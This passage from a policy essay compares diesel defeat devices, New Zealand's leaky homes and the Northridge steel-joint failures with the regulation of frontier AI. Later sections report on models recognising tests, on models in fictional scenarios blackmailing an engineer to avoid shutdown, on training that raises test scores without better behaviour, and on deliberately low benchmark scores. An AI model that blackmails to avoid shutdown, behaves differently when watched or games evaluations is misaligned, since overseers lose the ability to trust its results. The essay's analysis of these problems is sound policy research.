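The table sets each thing that engineers rely on to verify a collapse target beside its closest equivalent in frontier AI.

| What building verification relies on | Closest equivalent for frontier AI | Does AI have it? |
|---|---|---|
| A measurable definition of collapse | Capability thresholds | Partly; each developer sets its own |
| Maps of how often each strength of shaking occurs | Estimates of who will attempt misuse, how often and with what skill | No |
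| 44 shared records of real shaking | Benchmarks and attack exercises | Partly; no agreed set |
| Physics that predicts behaviour in stronger shaking | A theory that predicts behaviour in untested situations | No |
| Laboratory tests of beams and joints | Evaluations and trials with people | Partly; results date quickly |
| A required margin that grows with uncertainty | A stricter limit where the evidence is weak | No agreed rule |
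| Damage records from past earthquakes | Incident reports | Barely; mandatory reporting is new |
| Peer review under a standard method | Embedded evaluators | Partly; no common standards |
| Results that apply to a whole type of building | Results that carry over from one model to the next | No |

Carpenter and Ezell made a similar comparison with drug approval in *An FDA for AI?* (2024). Drug regulators usually know which kinds of harm to look for, such as liver damage, and have statistical methods for estimating how likely each one is. They can also identify the product and make sure that a company has tested it. Carpenter and Ezell found that frontier AI fits this arrangement badly because the product is hard to define, some harms are too poorly understood to be given probabilities, and several companies may take part in developing and using one system.

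With time and money, governments could fill some of these gaps by agreeing on definitions, paying for larger trials, training examiners and collecting incident reports. Engineers can publish earthquake records, but shared tests for AI models would need more secrecy because models can learn published questions during training. Kelly and colleagues kept 432 of their 544 questions private to keep them out of future models' training data.

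AI regulators could also borrow the rule that weaker evidence requires a larger margin. An evaluator with only a week to test a model could set a lower capability limit than one with three months and help from the developer's staff. The size of the margin would be a matter of judgement, as it largely is for buildings, but a developer could gain a higher limit by allowing better tests.

It is harder to make up for the lack of a theory that explains neural networks as well as physics explains buildings. Without one, an evaluator cannot infer from 30,000 safe answers how a model will respond to a request unlike any of them. No one can reliably predict future misuse either, because attackers adapt to each new model and safeguard.

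Building engineers can also reuse the design value of an approved steel frame for years. A frontier developer has much less reason to assume that a result still holds for its next model, which may have new abilities, so the developer has to redo much of the work.

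## How do performance targets fail when tests are gamed or nobody checks?

A performance target can fail even when the law sets it at the right level. In the United States, diesel engines met the limit on nitrogen oxides in the official test and exceeded it on the road. In New Zealand, a building code let builders choose how to keep water out, and tens of thousands of new homes leaked before the authorities dealt with the problem. Targets for frontier AI could fail in both ways, because models can often recognise a test and some harms may not appear until long after release.

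### Truck engines in the 1990s

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) limits how much nitrogen oxide (NOx), an ingredient of smog, a truck engine may emit. In the 1990s, manufacturers could use any technology as long as the engine passed a laboratory test. According to Heavy Duty Trucking (1998), that test simulated stop-and-go city driving.

Injecting fuel slightly later in a diesel engine's cycle reduces NOx but uses more fuel. Once computers controlled the timing, an engine could inject late in city conditions and early on a long, steady drive. EPA alleged that manufacturers had sold 1.3 million engines that did this, with highway emissions up to three times the permitted level.

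Suppose the limit is 4 grams of NOx per unit of work, and an engine emits 4 grams in the city and 12 on the highway. If it does 80% of its work on the highway, it averages 10.4 grams. The test result is still 4, because the test never includes a long drive at a steady speed.

EPA said it discovered the problem in 1997, while retesting an engine that had failed its first test. Morriss, Yandle and Dorchak argue in *Regulating by Litigation* (2004) that some EPA staff had known for years. In June 1991, Mercedes-Benz showed the agency data on a competitor's engine that changed its timing after running longer than the test lasts. A month later, a programmer told EPA that he had been hired to write such code for Detroit Diesel. Caterpillar, one of the companies EPA sued, helped fund the article, but both examples come from a congressional staff report.

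Seven manufacturers settled in October 1998 and paid $83.4 million, then the largest civil penalty for breaking an environmental law. EPA estimated their total spending under the settlement at more than $1 billion. The manufacturers denied breaking the law, arguing that the numerical limit applied only in the conditions the test represented. They had some grounds for this argument. Morriss and colleagues report that in 1972 EPA staff had considered the same problem in cars and recommended changing the test rather than rejecting vehicles for what they emitted outside it.

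The settlement added a European test with 13 steady operating conditions, which better represented highway driving. It also capped emissions across a wide range of real conditions at about 1.25 times the laboratory limit and required tests of engines already in use.

### Volkswagen in 2015

Volkswagen's software went further by detecting the test itself. It used signals including steering wheel position, speed, how long the engine had been running and air pressure, according to the EPA violation notice quoted in Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*. The software turned the emission controls fully on only during the test, according to EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. In normal driving, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted NOx.

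Volkswagen did this undetected for nearly seven years, despite routine checks on cars already sold. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a nonprofit research group, commissioned West Virginia University to test three diesel cars, two of them Volkswagens, on the road. The results led EPA and California's air regulator to investigate. Volkswagen first denied using a defeat device, the legal term for a feature that weakens emission controls outside the test, but admitted it in September 2015.

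In January 2017, the Justice Department announced that Volkswagen would plead guilty to three felonies and pay $2.8 billion in criminal penalties and $1.5 billion in civil penalties in a case involving about 590,000 cars. FOX 9's *Volkswagen pleads guilty to evading U.S. pollution rules* put Volkswagen's total cost from the scandal at about $21 billion, including repairs and buybacks.

### The law of the test

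*The Law of the Test* (2017), Coglianese and Nash's study of the truck engines, argues that a performance rule in practice requires firms to pass a test. The main attraction of such a rule is that firms can choose their own methods, but they can use that freedom to pass the test while defeating its purpose. Coglianese and Nash summarize the study in *The Challenges of Performance-Based Regulation* and conclude that regulators have to anticipate how firms will respond to a test and keep looking for evasion. They report that the truck engines released more than a million excess tons of NOx and may have contributed to over 4,100 premature deaths.

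Performance targets depend more on measurement than prescriptive rules do, because an inspector who cannot trust the measured result has no required method to check instead. Firms can cheat on prescriptive rules too. Volkswagen, for example, could have installed a required emission control and written software to switch it off.

A target can also fail without any cheating. The first American performance test for air bags used crash dummies the size of an average man, according to The Regulatory Review's *What Volkswagen Reveals about the Limits of Performance-Based Regulation*. Air bags that passed the test protected many people but killed some children and smaller adults in otherwise minor accidents. The manufacturers had designed for the passenger in the test, and regulators later required dummies of different sizes. Caterpillar described a similar pressure in 1978, when it told EPA that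 engine makers had "no choice but to design engines to meet whatever test is prescribed".

### New Zealand's leaky homes

Layton recounts in *Regulating the Building Industry* that New Zealand replaced its prescriptive building rules with a performance-based code on 1 January 1993. The government wanted more innovation and efficiency. Builders could still use officially approved methods, or they could propose an "alternative solution" and support it with tests, expert advice or comparisons with approved methods. The same reform let private certifiers compete with councils to approve and inspect buildings.

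From the mid-1990s, builders in New Zealand put up many Mediterranean-style houses with no eaves. The walls had a continuous outer layer of stucco, fibre cement or plaster-coated polystyrene, often with no gap behind it for water to drain away. From 1995, many of the timber frames were untreated. New Zealand is wetter than the Mediterranean, and wind drives rain into cracks and joints. Water got behind the cladding, stayed there and rotted the frames.

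*Weathertight buildings* (Zuccollo and Hensen, 2012) points out that the industry adopted the new style and the untreated timber separately, for different reasons. Each change removed a defence against moisture that older houses had. Even people who warned about particular changes did not foresee how badly the combination could fail, and most of those involved were slow to accept the early evidence.

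In 2009, the consultancy PwC estimated that about 42,000 homes were affected and that repairs and related costs would come to NZ$11.3 billion in 2008 dollars, or roughly NZ$270,000 per home. PwC put the number of homes between 22,000 and 89,000. At the same average cost, the total could range from about NZ$6 billion to NZ$24 billion. These figures exclude other types of building and the health effects of mould and stress.

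Layton notes that a repair bill does not show whether the reform did more harm than good. He estimates the bill at about NZ$1.4 billion after converting it to 1991 prices, discounting future costs and making several other adjustments. He calculates that the reform would have paid for itself if it had made construction about 1.8% more productive, but he seems to have discounted the repairs and not the value of construction. Discounting both would raise the break-even gain to about 3.5%, if construction was spread evenly over the period. Layton says the actual gain is hard to quantify.

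Many builders had gone out of business by the time owners sought compensation. Anyone found negligent had to cover the shares of others at fault who could not pay, so councils often paid much of the compensation. The government eventually offered eligible owners a quarter of their approved repair costs, and participating councils contributed another quarter. Owners who accepted could no longer sue the government or those councils, and still had to cover the other half.

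### Did the target fail, or the checking?

An architect writing in Building Today defends the code, arguing that "not one leaky building complied" with it. He says the approved methods before 2004 did not include face-sealed cladding, which traps water behind it. On this view, the target was sound, but the people who approved the houses failed to enforce it.

He is right about the law, almost by definition, because a leaking house breaks a rule that houses must keep water out. But an official approving a new house could not tell whether its frame would rot five years later. To judge that, the official needed good evidence of how the whole wall would perform in New Zealand's weather, and the industry had done little physical testing of the new designs. If nobody can check a target in time, it may help an owner sue after a leak but won't prevent one.

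In the thesis *Enhancing Performance-Based Regulation* (2010), Mumford also partly blames the change of regime. Under the old standards, technology changed gradually by trial and error, and established institutions gathered what people learned. The new code allowed bigger changes but displaced those institutions, and nothing replaced them. Layton cites the scholar Peter May's opinion that leaks would have occurred under the old rules too, but that someone would very likely have dealt with them before they became a crisis. Similar moisture problems had appeared in British Columbia and the United States under different regimes.

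New Zealand kept performance-based regulation when it replaced its building regime in 2004, but made it more conservative. Councils now need accreditation to approve buildings, and face-sealed cladding goes over a drainage cavity. The architect complains that detailed approved methods, originally meant for simple buildings, have become the norm.

The diesel and housing failures call for different remedies. Anyone with the right equipment could have measured a new Volkswagen's excess emissions by testing it on the road, but no inspection of a finished house could have found rot that had not yet started, even if the builder had hidden nothing.

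### Models can often recognise a test

An AI model has to read a test to take it, so it can pick up clues that it is being tested. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models which of 746 records of conversations and tasks came from evaluations and which came from real use. Scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, compared with 0.5 for guessing. A score of 0.76 means that, given one record of each kind, the model would rate the evaluation as more test-like about 76% of the time. Among the models tested from each of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, the company's newest scored highest.

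Earlier research had found signs of the same ability. Li and colleagues recount that in 2025 Apollo Research, a safety research organisation, found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about being evaluated in up to a third of its runs on some tests. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) reports that this model often understood a test's precise purpose. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that by 2026 an outside evaluator had declined to give an assessment of one frontier model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often.

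Recognising a test does not necessarily change what a model does. Li and colleagues asked the models directly whether they were being tested, so their results don't show how often a model considers this unprompted or whether it then acts differently. If its behaviour does change, it might behave better because it is being tested, or worse because nothing in a simulation has real consequences. A regulator therefore can't correct for this by adding a fixed margin to every score.

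Volkswagen's engineers wrote software to detect emissions tests, but a model can learn to detect tests without anyone intending it. Li and colleagues cite research in which training aimed only at improving the capabilities of OpenAI's o3 also led it to reason about evaluations. A ban on defeat devices that covered only deliberate design would therefore miss much of the problem.

### Better scores without better behaviour

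Developers can also improve a model's test score without improving its behaviour elsewhere. Anthropic's researchers demonstrated this on their own models in *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026). They used fictional scenarios in which a model can pursue its goal by acting unethically, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid shutdown. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in an average of 22% of trials across three such evaluations.

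The researchers then trained the model on thousands of similar scenarios in which an AI behaved well, but this reduced the misbehaviour rate only to 15%. Training on responses that also explained the ethical reasons for behaving well reduced it to about 3%, and a larger set of these responses reduced it to about 1%. However, training on cases like the test did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits of other situations.

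A different training set, in which the model advised users facing ethical dilemmas, improved test results as much as the largest set of test-like cases did, though it was about one twenty-eighth the size. The resulting model also did better on the audits.

If a law had required a misbehaviour rate below 5% on the original test, the models from both approaches would have passed. An official who saw only the score could not have told which model had improved more beyond the test. Kutasov and colleagues warn that training on cases like the test makes misalignment harder to detect without substantially reducing it. A developer could do this in good faith by fixing the failures its test had found.

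The same research contains a parallel to the leaky homes. Most of the safety training for Claude 4 was ordinary chat. That had been enough when people mainly used models for conversation, but not once models could use software tools and act on their own. Developers may later give a model longer tasks, wider access to computers and less human review, with a good reason for each change. An evaluation of the model as first released would provide little evidence about the risk of all three changes together.

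### How far the remedies carry over

Unannounced tests work well against a firm that prepares for a known exam. After the Volkswagen case, EPA told manufacturers it would add evaluations to look for defeat devices, according to Fleet Maintenance's *EPA sends Notice of Violation of the Clean Air Act to Volkswagen*. An AI regulator could likewise keep some tests secret, making it harder for developers to train on similar cases. Secrecy is less useful against a model that recognises tests, because the model can respond to clues in a task it has never seen, so the tests also have to resemble real use. Li and colleagues recommend reporting a test's safety results alongside how easily models recognise the test. A regulator could then see which scores to trust least.

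Monitoring in use avoids some of this difficulty because it measures behaviour outside the test. It exposed Volkswagen's cheating, and AI developers could do it more thoroughly than carmakers because they can record every exchange with a model running on their own servers. A regulator could require developers to check a sample of those records against the results they reported before release. But this would require privacy protections, and the records would not show what a user did after the conversation ended. Developers also cannot monitor copies running on other people's computers. And monitoring finds failures only after they happen, which is too late if a single failure could be catastrophic.

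Using several measures helped to fix the truck test, and separate audits revealed the weakness in Anthropic's training. But the measures have to fail for different reasons. Suppose each of two tests misses one dangerous model in ten. If their errors are unrelated, only one dangerous model in a hundred gets past both. If both miss the same models because those models recognise tests, the second test adds nothing. An audit may also lose its value once the law requires developers to pass it, because they then have a reason to train for it. Researchers can look for evidence inside a model as well as in its answers, but Li and colleagues note that outsiders cannot look inside closed models, so a regulator would need a right of access.

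Penalties carry over least well to AI. The 1998 civil penalty came to about $64 per engine. EPA estimated that the software improved fuel economy by 4% to 8%, which would have saved the owner of a truck that used $20,000 of fuel a year roughly $800 to $1,500 annually and given the manufacturer a strong selling point. The truck penalties evidently didn't deter Volkswagen, which started selling its cars about a decade after that settlement and later faced civil and criminal penalties of about $7,300 per car. Larger penalties could discourage an AI developer from hiding evidence, but they can't deter behaviour that nobody at the company intended or knows about.

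A duty to disclose would be more practical. The government alleged, among other things, that the truck manufacturers had not adequately told EPA about their software (Federal Register, 1998). An AI law could require developers to look for differences between a model's behaviour in tests and in real use, and report what they find. A regulator could then penalise a developer for failing to look or for concealing the results, without having to prove that anyone designed the model to cheat.

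None of this gives early warning of a failure that takes years to develop. Mumford suggests openly treating new building methods as experiments. New Zealand could have allowed a few hundred houses with the new cladding and opened up some of their walls after several winters before approving thousands more. An AI developer could similarly give a new model to a limited group of users and extend access as evidence accumulates. This would work best for failures common enough to show up in a small trial. But newer models might arrive before the results did, as with the laboratory trial of novices.

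## What happens when the prescribed method is wrong?

A prescriptive requirement can fail even when firms follow it faithfully, because the prescribed method may not work. In 1988, for example, the building code endorsed the standard welded joint in Californian steel frames and penalised alternatives. Six years later, the Northridge earthquake cracked the joint in about a hundred buildings. A law that prescribes a particular safeguard or test for AI carries the same risk, and conditions change much faster in AI than in construction.

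### The joint and the tests behind it

A steel moment frame resists sideways shaking through the joints between its beams and columns. It needs no diagonal braces or structural walls, so the floors stay open. In a strong earthquake, the beams should absorb energy by bending permanently near their ends while the joints hold.

Each beam has a cross-section like a capital I. To make the standard joint, a welder fused the top and bottom bars of the I, called flanges, directly to the column. Bolts connected the upright part, called the web, to a small plate on the column. This was the usual joint in California by the mid-1970s, according to Reis and Bonowitz's *State of the Art Report on Past Performance of Steel Moment-Frame Buildings*, a history that FEMA funded after Northridge. It was also the cheapest in a 1979 industry comparison, in which welding the web added 7% to 25% to the cost and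 a design with bolted flange plates cost twice as much.

The main support for the joint came from tests that Popov and Stephen published in 1972. Hamburger, a structural engineer who helped lead the investigation after Northridge, credits this research with making the joint standard in the western United States (*Welded Steel Moment Resisting Frames*). Yet four of the five test joints with bolted webs had fractured abruptly, and later tests were no more reassuring. The table gives some results in radians of permanent bending (0.02 radians is a little over one degree).

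| Tests published | Depth of beams | Result | Researchers' conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1972 | Up to 24 inches | Four of five joints with bolted webs broke abruptly, after bending at least 0.02 radians | Excellent ductility overall |
| 1985 | 18 inches | Six of eight joints failed in a brittle way | Design validated for a 47-storey tower |
| 1987–88 | 18 and 21 inches | Only four of eight typical joints bent more than 0.01 radians | Fractures are dangerous, but well-made joints are adequate |
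| 1993 | 21 and 24 inches | Only one of eight joints reached 0.015 radians | The joint needs a careful review |

Researchers usually blamed the fractures on poor workmanship and expected careful inspection to prevent them. Engelhardt and Husain, who ran the 1993 tests, had suggested two years earlier that the industry review its welding and quality control. A welding expert replied that they were wrong to treat their test joints as typical of current construction. Their full results appeared a month before the earthquake, and inspections after the quake showed that the faults they had described were common.

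Engineers also used the joint well beyond what anyone had tested. No research programme before 1994 tested beams deeper than 24 inches or heavier than 76 pounds per foot. Many of the fractures found after Northridge were in beams 30 or 36 inches deep, some weighing 300 pounds per foot. The tests for the 47-storey tower used 18-inch beams, although the tower was to have 36-inch beams. Popov later regretted that he "wasn't sufficiently loudmouthed" about the joints.

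### Missed warnings in 1971 and 1989

After the 1971 San Fernando earthquake, engineers surveyed 30 completed steel buildings and reported no structural damage to their frames. They probably did not look closely at the joints, which were behind ceilings and fireproofing. In two 52-storey towers still under construction in Los Angeles, the number of cracked welds in the lowest two storeys had apparently risen by a quarter. The surveyors called the potential problem "disquieting". But welding alone can cause small cracks, and the framing on those floors was unusual. Decades later, experts still disagreed about how much the earthquake had contributed.

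The 1989 Loma Prieta earthquake damaged joints in at least five steel buildings around San Francisco Bay. Engineers discovered most of this damage only after the Northridge earthquake prompted them to inspect the buildings. One six-storey building had shown only minor cracks in its finishes in 1989. Seven years later, inspectors found 107 damaged joints there, and repairs cost about $2.5 million. In another, inspectors found 28 cracked welds. Most were reportedly made by one welder, whom the contractor had already fired.

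Few of these frames had yet been through strong shaking, and a frame with broken joints could look undamaged from the outside. Engineers therefore took the lack of visible damage as evidence that the design worked.

### The 1988 rule

The 1988 edition of the Uniform Building Code, the model code on which California relied, allowed engineers to treat the standard joint as strong enough if it met a few conditions. Anyone who preferred a different joint had to design it for 125% of the beam's bending strength. Hamburger describes this as a requirement to use the standard joint unless the engineer proved that another would work, but the wording that Reis and Bonowitz reproduce is closer to a strong default with an added strength requirement for alternatives.

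The rule cannot have caused most of the problem by itself. The joint had been standard for over a decade, alternatives already cost more, and some of the buildings that cracked at Northridge were up to 30 years old. But the code approved the joint without limiting it to the sizes researchers had tested. Engineers and the writers of design software concentrated on beams and columns and assumed the joint would work. The same edition also allowed the part of the column inside the joint to distort more. Researchers later concluded that too much distortion there increased the strain on the welds.

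### What Northridge revealed

The earthquake struck on 17 January 1994. Workers noticed cracks in the exposed joints of the Getty Museum, which was then under construction. At Santa Clarita's city hall, a broken bolt fell out when an engineer opened a ceiling. As inspectors removed fireproofing from other buildings, they found welds that had snapped with little of the bending that engineers expected. Some cracks ran into the columns.

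Early counts of the damage were too high because inspectors included small welding flaws that dated from construction, which made up about two thirds of the supposed damage. Reis and Bonowitz think the right total is probably about a hundred damaged buildings. Of 155 buildings with adequate inspections, 90 had at least one damaged joint, but only three had damage in more than half of their inspected joints.

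*A Policy Guide to Steel Moment-Frame Construction* (Hamburger, 2000) gives a lower share, with actual damage in about a third of the nearly 200 buildings that owners inspected under a Los Angeles ordinance. The difference may come partly from which buildings were counted. Reis and Bonowitz used a list that included about two dozen buildings outside the city, some with obvious damage of other kinds, and they left out buildings where inspectors had checked very few joints.

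No welded steel frame collapsed, and the fractures caused no deaths or serious injuries. The buildings therefore met the code's basic aim of protecting life, but some had cracked in weaker shaking than engineers had designed them for. Later research found that frames with the old joint had a higher risk of collapse than engineers wanted for new buildings.

The damage was expensive even without a collapse. Inspecting one joint cost between a few hundred dollars and more than $1,000, and repairing one typically cost $10,000 to $20,000. A large building could have several thousand joints. Using the standard joint did not fully protect firms from lawsuits. The owners of one building in Santa Monica sued its contractor, steel fabricator, inspector and structural engineer, along with the maker of the welding wire. The wire maker settled for $6 million and the others for a combined $5.5 million.

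### Why the joint broke

The joint was weakest where the beam met the column, and stress concentrated there. The bottom flange was particularly hard to weld. The welder often sat on top of the beam and had to stop and restart at the web, which tended to leave defects in the middle of the weld. A steel strip that supported the molten metal stayed in place afterwards and hid those defects from inspectors.

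The industry had also changed almost everything around the joint since the early tests:

- Builders adopted a faster welding process in the late 1960s. The most common wire for it came with no specified toughness, which is resistance to the spread of a crack.
- To save labour, engineers used fewer rigid joints and larger beams, which increased the strain on each joint.
- Steel mills began to produce beams that were stronger than designers had specified, so the weld could be weaker than the beam it was supposed to outlast.

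Each change had an economic reason, and the drawing of the joint stayed much the same. An official who compared a new building with the approved drawing would have found nothing wrong.

The Kobe earthquake caused similar fractures in Japan a year after Northridge. Japanese builders used different details under a different code, so the American rule cannot fully explain the fractures. Engineers in both countries had trusted welded steel more than the evidence justified.

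### From one approved joint to a test and a list

Builders kept using the old joint for months after the earthquake, even in Los Angeles, because officials had neither the authority nor enough data to stop them. In September 1994, the publisher of the Uniform Building Code removed the joint from the code in an emergency change. Engineers then had to show that their own designs would perform in cyclic tests, which bend a joint back and forth.

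The new rule was close to a pure performance target, and few builders could use it. At first there was no agreed pass mark. Testing took too long for fast projects, and a failed test could end a project. Many developers switched to other structural systems, and Hamburger judges that the rule made new welded frames impractical.

The tests were also weak evidence of reliability. Officials eventually asked for two or three tests that matched the planned joint. But a design that fails 78% of tests would still pass two in a row about 5% of the time (0.22² ≈ 0.05), so two passes rule out only very bad designs. Engineers learn more from watching how a joint bends than from whether it passes, but Reis and Bonowitz, like earlier researchers, still fault the rule for ignoring reliability.

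FEMA meanwhile paid for most of a six-year, $12 million research programme, which ran hundreds of laboratory tests and thousands of computer analyses and ended in 2000 with design criteria for eight types of joint. The American Institute of Steel Construction (AISC), an industry body that writes standards, then set up a review panel of engineers, researchers, fabricators and building officials. In 2005 the panel published its first list of prequalified connections, which are joints that engineers may use without new tests because earlier tests showed that they perform. Hamburger (2014), in *AISC 358*, writes that this list of three types made welded frames practical again in areas of high earthquake risk, eleven years after Northridge.

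The current rule, in AISC's *Seismic Provisions for Structural Steel Buildings* (2022), combines a performance test with a list of approved methods. In the most ductile class of frame, a joint must allow a storey to lean by 4% of its height while the joint keeps at least 80% of the beam's bending strength. An engineer can meet this requirement in three ways:

1. Use a joint from the published list.
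2. Use another joint that has gone through the same kind of prequalification.
3. Submit at least two cyclic tests that represent the sizes, materials and welding of the project.

Unlike the 1988 rule, the list limits where each joint may be used. According to Modern Steel Construction (2016), the panel cannot approve a joint without large-scale tests, and strict rules restrict how far it can extend the results to larger beams. The panel approved one bolted joint, for example, for beams up to 24 inches deep and 55 pounds per foot. An engineer using it on a heavier beam needs new evidence.

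The performance requirement also helps the panel judge designs that the rule's writers had not foreseen. One company proposed a joint in which a steel link, rather than the beam, would bend in an earthquake. The design did not fit the code's definition of this kind of frame and was deliberately too weak to meet the 80% requirement. The panel asked for two studies comparing it with an approved joint. Both found essentially the same performance, so the panel listed the new joint for beams up to 16 inches deep, and AISC then changed the general rule to allow such designs.

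Engineers are still correcting the list of approved joints more than thirty years after the earthquake. AISC's *Prequalified Connections for Special and Intermediate Steel Moment Frames for Seismic Applications* (2022) has eleven chapters on approved types of joint. The draft of the next edition, due in 2027, changes some welding requirements to make brittle fracture less likely, according to AISC's *Next Edition Prequalified Connections Standard Available for Comment* (2024).

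### How one rule spreads one flaw

Suppose engineers can choose among ten types of joint, and each type has an independent 10% chance of having a serious hidden flaw. If the building code requires the same type in 1,000 buildings, there is a 10% chance that all 1,000 are flawed. If each type is used in 100 buildings instead, the expected number of flawed buildings is 100, the same as before, but the chance that all 1,000 are flawed falls to 1 in 10 billion. With several types in use, engineers can also compare them after a moderate earthquake and stop using any that cracked.

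A mandate removes that comparison. The 1988 code placed an extra burden on alternatives, which gave engineers one more reason not to try them, and official approval gave them less reason to question the standard joint. Responsibility for checking the method had largely moved from engineers to the people who wrote the code, who had no programme for testing the joint at the sizes in use.

However, using a variety of joints raises the chance that at least one is flawed, from 10% with one type to 65% with ten. That is a reasonable tradeoff when the harm is roughly proportional to the number of bad buildings, but a poor one if a single failure is enough to cause a catastrophe. If any one of ten AI developers could cause irreversible harm, ten different safeguards would give society ten chances of relying on a bad one. A single shared safeguard would be safer, provided it was no more likely to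 be flawed than the others.

Uniformity also made the problem easier to fix. Once engineers understood the fractures, they knew which joint to examine in welded frames built over the previous thirty years, and one emergency change removed that joint from the model code.

### What could a law prescribe for AI?

The table rates five candidates by how well people understand them now. The ratings are judgements based on the earlier sections' evidence about security, testing and training.

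| Possible requirement | How well understood? | How the prescription could be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Specific controls on access to model weights | Fairly well, from long experience in computer security | A thief uses a route that the listed controls do not block |
| Incident reports by a fixed deadline | Well as a procedure, less well on what should count | The definition excludes an event that would have been an early warning |
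| Monitoring of how people use a model | Partly, and mainly on the developer's own servers | Harm comes from a copy elsewhere, or from requests that look harmless |
| A fixed evaluation protocol | Partly, and the results date quickly | The model recognises the test, or better tools bring out more ability |
| A particular training method | Poorly | Test scores improve but behaviour elsewhere does not |

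Training methods are most like the welded joint. When Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on scenarios like those in their test, its test score improved but its behaviour in separate audits did not. A legislator who saw only the score could reasonably have required every developer to use the method. That law would have spread a weak technique across the industry and given developers less reason to look for a better one.

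A prescription is less risky if it adds a precaution without displacing another. A developer that must use hardware security keys can still isolate its servers and screen its staff. If the keys prove to be of little use, the main loss is their cost. But a steel frame has only one joint where a beam meets a column, so requiring a bad joint rules out a better one. Prescribing a training method is more like prescribing a joint, because training methods interact and a developer has limited time and computing power for each model. Even an added precaution can do harm if managers treat it as sufficient, as engineers did with the joint.

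### The case for prescription

A developer that knows exactly what the law requires can plan and budget for it. The steel industry lacked that certainty after September 1994, when engineers had to prove performance but had no agreed way to do it, and many builders abandoned the system. A small AI company would face a similar problem if the law required it to prove that its model was safe but specified no method.

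Prescribed steps are also easy to inspect. A regulator with few technical staff can check for hardware keys across the whole industry, but may be able to run a ninety-day attack test at only a few companies.

The strongest reason to prescribe methods, even though some may prove wrong, is that prescription sets a minimum standard for careless firms. A careful developer would probably use hardware keys, keep access records and report a serious incident anyway. A company in a hurry might not, and could argue that it had still met a vague duty to take reasonable care. If a step is cheap, well understood and compatible with better ones, waiting for proof that it is sufficient would needlessly leave easy attacks open. Access controls and incident reports meet these conditions today, but training methods do not.

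### How AI prescriptions go out of date

The steel joint became more dangerous over about two decades as the beams, welds and materials around it changed, but a prescribed AI test can lose its meaning within months. SWE-bench Verified measures whether a model can fix problems in real software projects. Developers long used it to compare models, so a legislator might have chosen it to measure a model's ability to work alone. In February 2026, OpenAI said the test had lost its value, according to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026). Models had seen some of the problems in training, which could raise their scores, and many of the tests OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions, which could lower them. A law that still required the benchmark would oblige developers to report a score that could be too high or too low.

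Scores on a sound test can also rise faster than legislators can respond. In *ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026), the ARC Prize Foundation introduced a reasoning test on which leading models scored under 1%, though people could solve all of its environments. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup, according to the ARC Prize results quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026). If a law passed in March had required extra safeguards for models scoring above 50%, a model would have crossed that seemingly remote limit in eight months. California requires developers to review their safety frameworks only once a year.

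The same model scored 100% with a setup adapted for OpenAI's models. If a law had prescribed the standard setup, the recorded score would have been only 70.3%. Letting each developer choose its setup would reveal more ability, but it would make scores harder to compare and make it easy for a developer to get a low score on purpose. A regulator could require both a standard run and the developer's best attempt, and apply the limit to the higher score.

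Compute thresholds, such as the 10²⁶ training operations in California's law, are another proxy that ages. The number is easy to state, and a developer can estimate it before training begins, when nobody can yet test the model. But better algorithms let developers reach the same ability with less computing. Suppose these improvements cut the computing needed for a given ability to a third each year:

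| Years after the law | Operations needed for the same ability |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²⁴ |

Under this assumption, a model as capable as those the law was meant to cover would fall below a threshold of 10²⁶ within the first year and below one of 10²⁵ during the third. Distillation from a stronger model can make this happen sooner. A training threshold also doesn't count the extra computing a model uses while answering, which can improve its results.

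The largest developers may stay above the threshold by training ever larger models, so the law could continue to cover them while missing dangerous models from smaller companies. If the aim is to cover only the most advanced models, a fixed threshold eventually covers too many, because ordinary models also cross it as computing becomes cheaper. The law then burdens companies far behind the frontier. Legislators therefore have to decide whether the threshold is meant to identify models with dangerous abilities or only the most advanced models, because they would need to lower it over time for the first aim and raise it for the second.

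A compute threshold still works reasonably well as a first filter for choosing which models to examine more closely, but it is much weaker as evidence that a model below it is safe. Officials could also single out models below the threshold when tests show dangerous abilities, as the EU's AI Office can.

AISC's list suggests how to write prescriptions that age better. An AI regulator could approve an evaluation protocol only for models with certain tools, working on their own for up to a stated time, and let the approval expire after six months. A developer whose model fell outside those limits would have to run new tests, as an engineer would for a beam heavier than the list allows. The regulator would need to renew its list far faster than the steel industry did, which is more realistic for access controls than for tests of new abilities. If an approval lapsed, developers would at least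 know they could no longer rely on it.

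## Does requiring a safety plan from each developer avoid the choice?

Requiring a safety plan lets a legislature act when it can neither specify the right method nor measure the outcome. The requirement postpones the choice between methods and outcomes and passes it first to the developer, which puts its own methods and targets in the plan, and then to whoever judges whether they are good enough. In the North Sea, a government regulator judges the plans and can reject weak ones. Frontier AI developers have mostly judged their own plans, with mixed results.

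### What the design assumes about firms

According to the National Academies' *Summary Assessment*, plan requirements may be desirable when the danger comes from the features of individual facilities and how those features interact, which the regulator may not know about. An oil platform fits this description because its risk depends on its layout, its wells and the order of maintenance work. A frontier model also fits, because the developer knows how it trained the model, which tools the model can use and who has access to it, while an official knows mainly what the developer reports.

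The design works only if a firm can analyse its own risks and either wants to or expects to be caught if it does not. Some firms lack the ability. The United States has about 1,500 local gas distribution systems, and around 600 of them serve fewer than 1,000 customers each, according to the case studies that Coglianese and the National Academies committee worked on. These small operators average fewer than two dozen employees, most of them technicians and office staff. Such a company might be safer with a list of instructions than with an order to analyse its own hazards.

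Frontier developers have plenty of experts, so their motives are the bigger worry. A developer earns the revenue from an early release, while other people would bear most of the harm from a catastrophe. Developers also understand their models less well than they appear to. An oil company understands how gas leaks and burns, but an AI developer cannot reliably predict how its model will behave in a new situation.

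### Piper Alpha and the safety case

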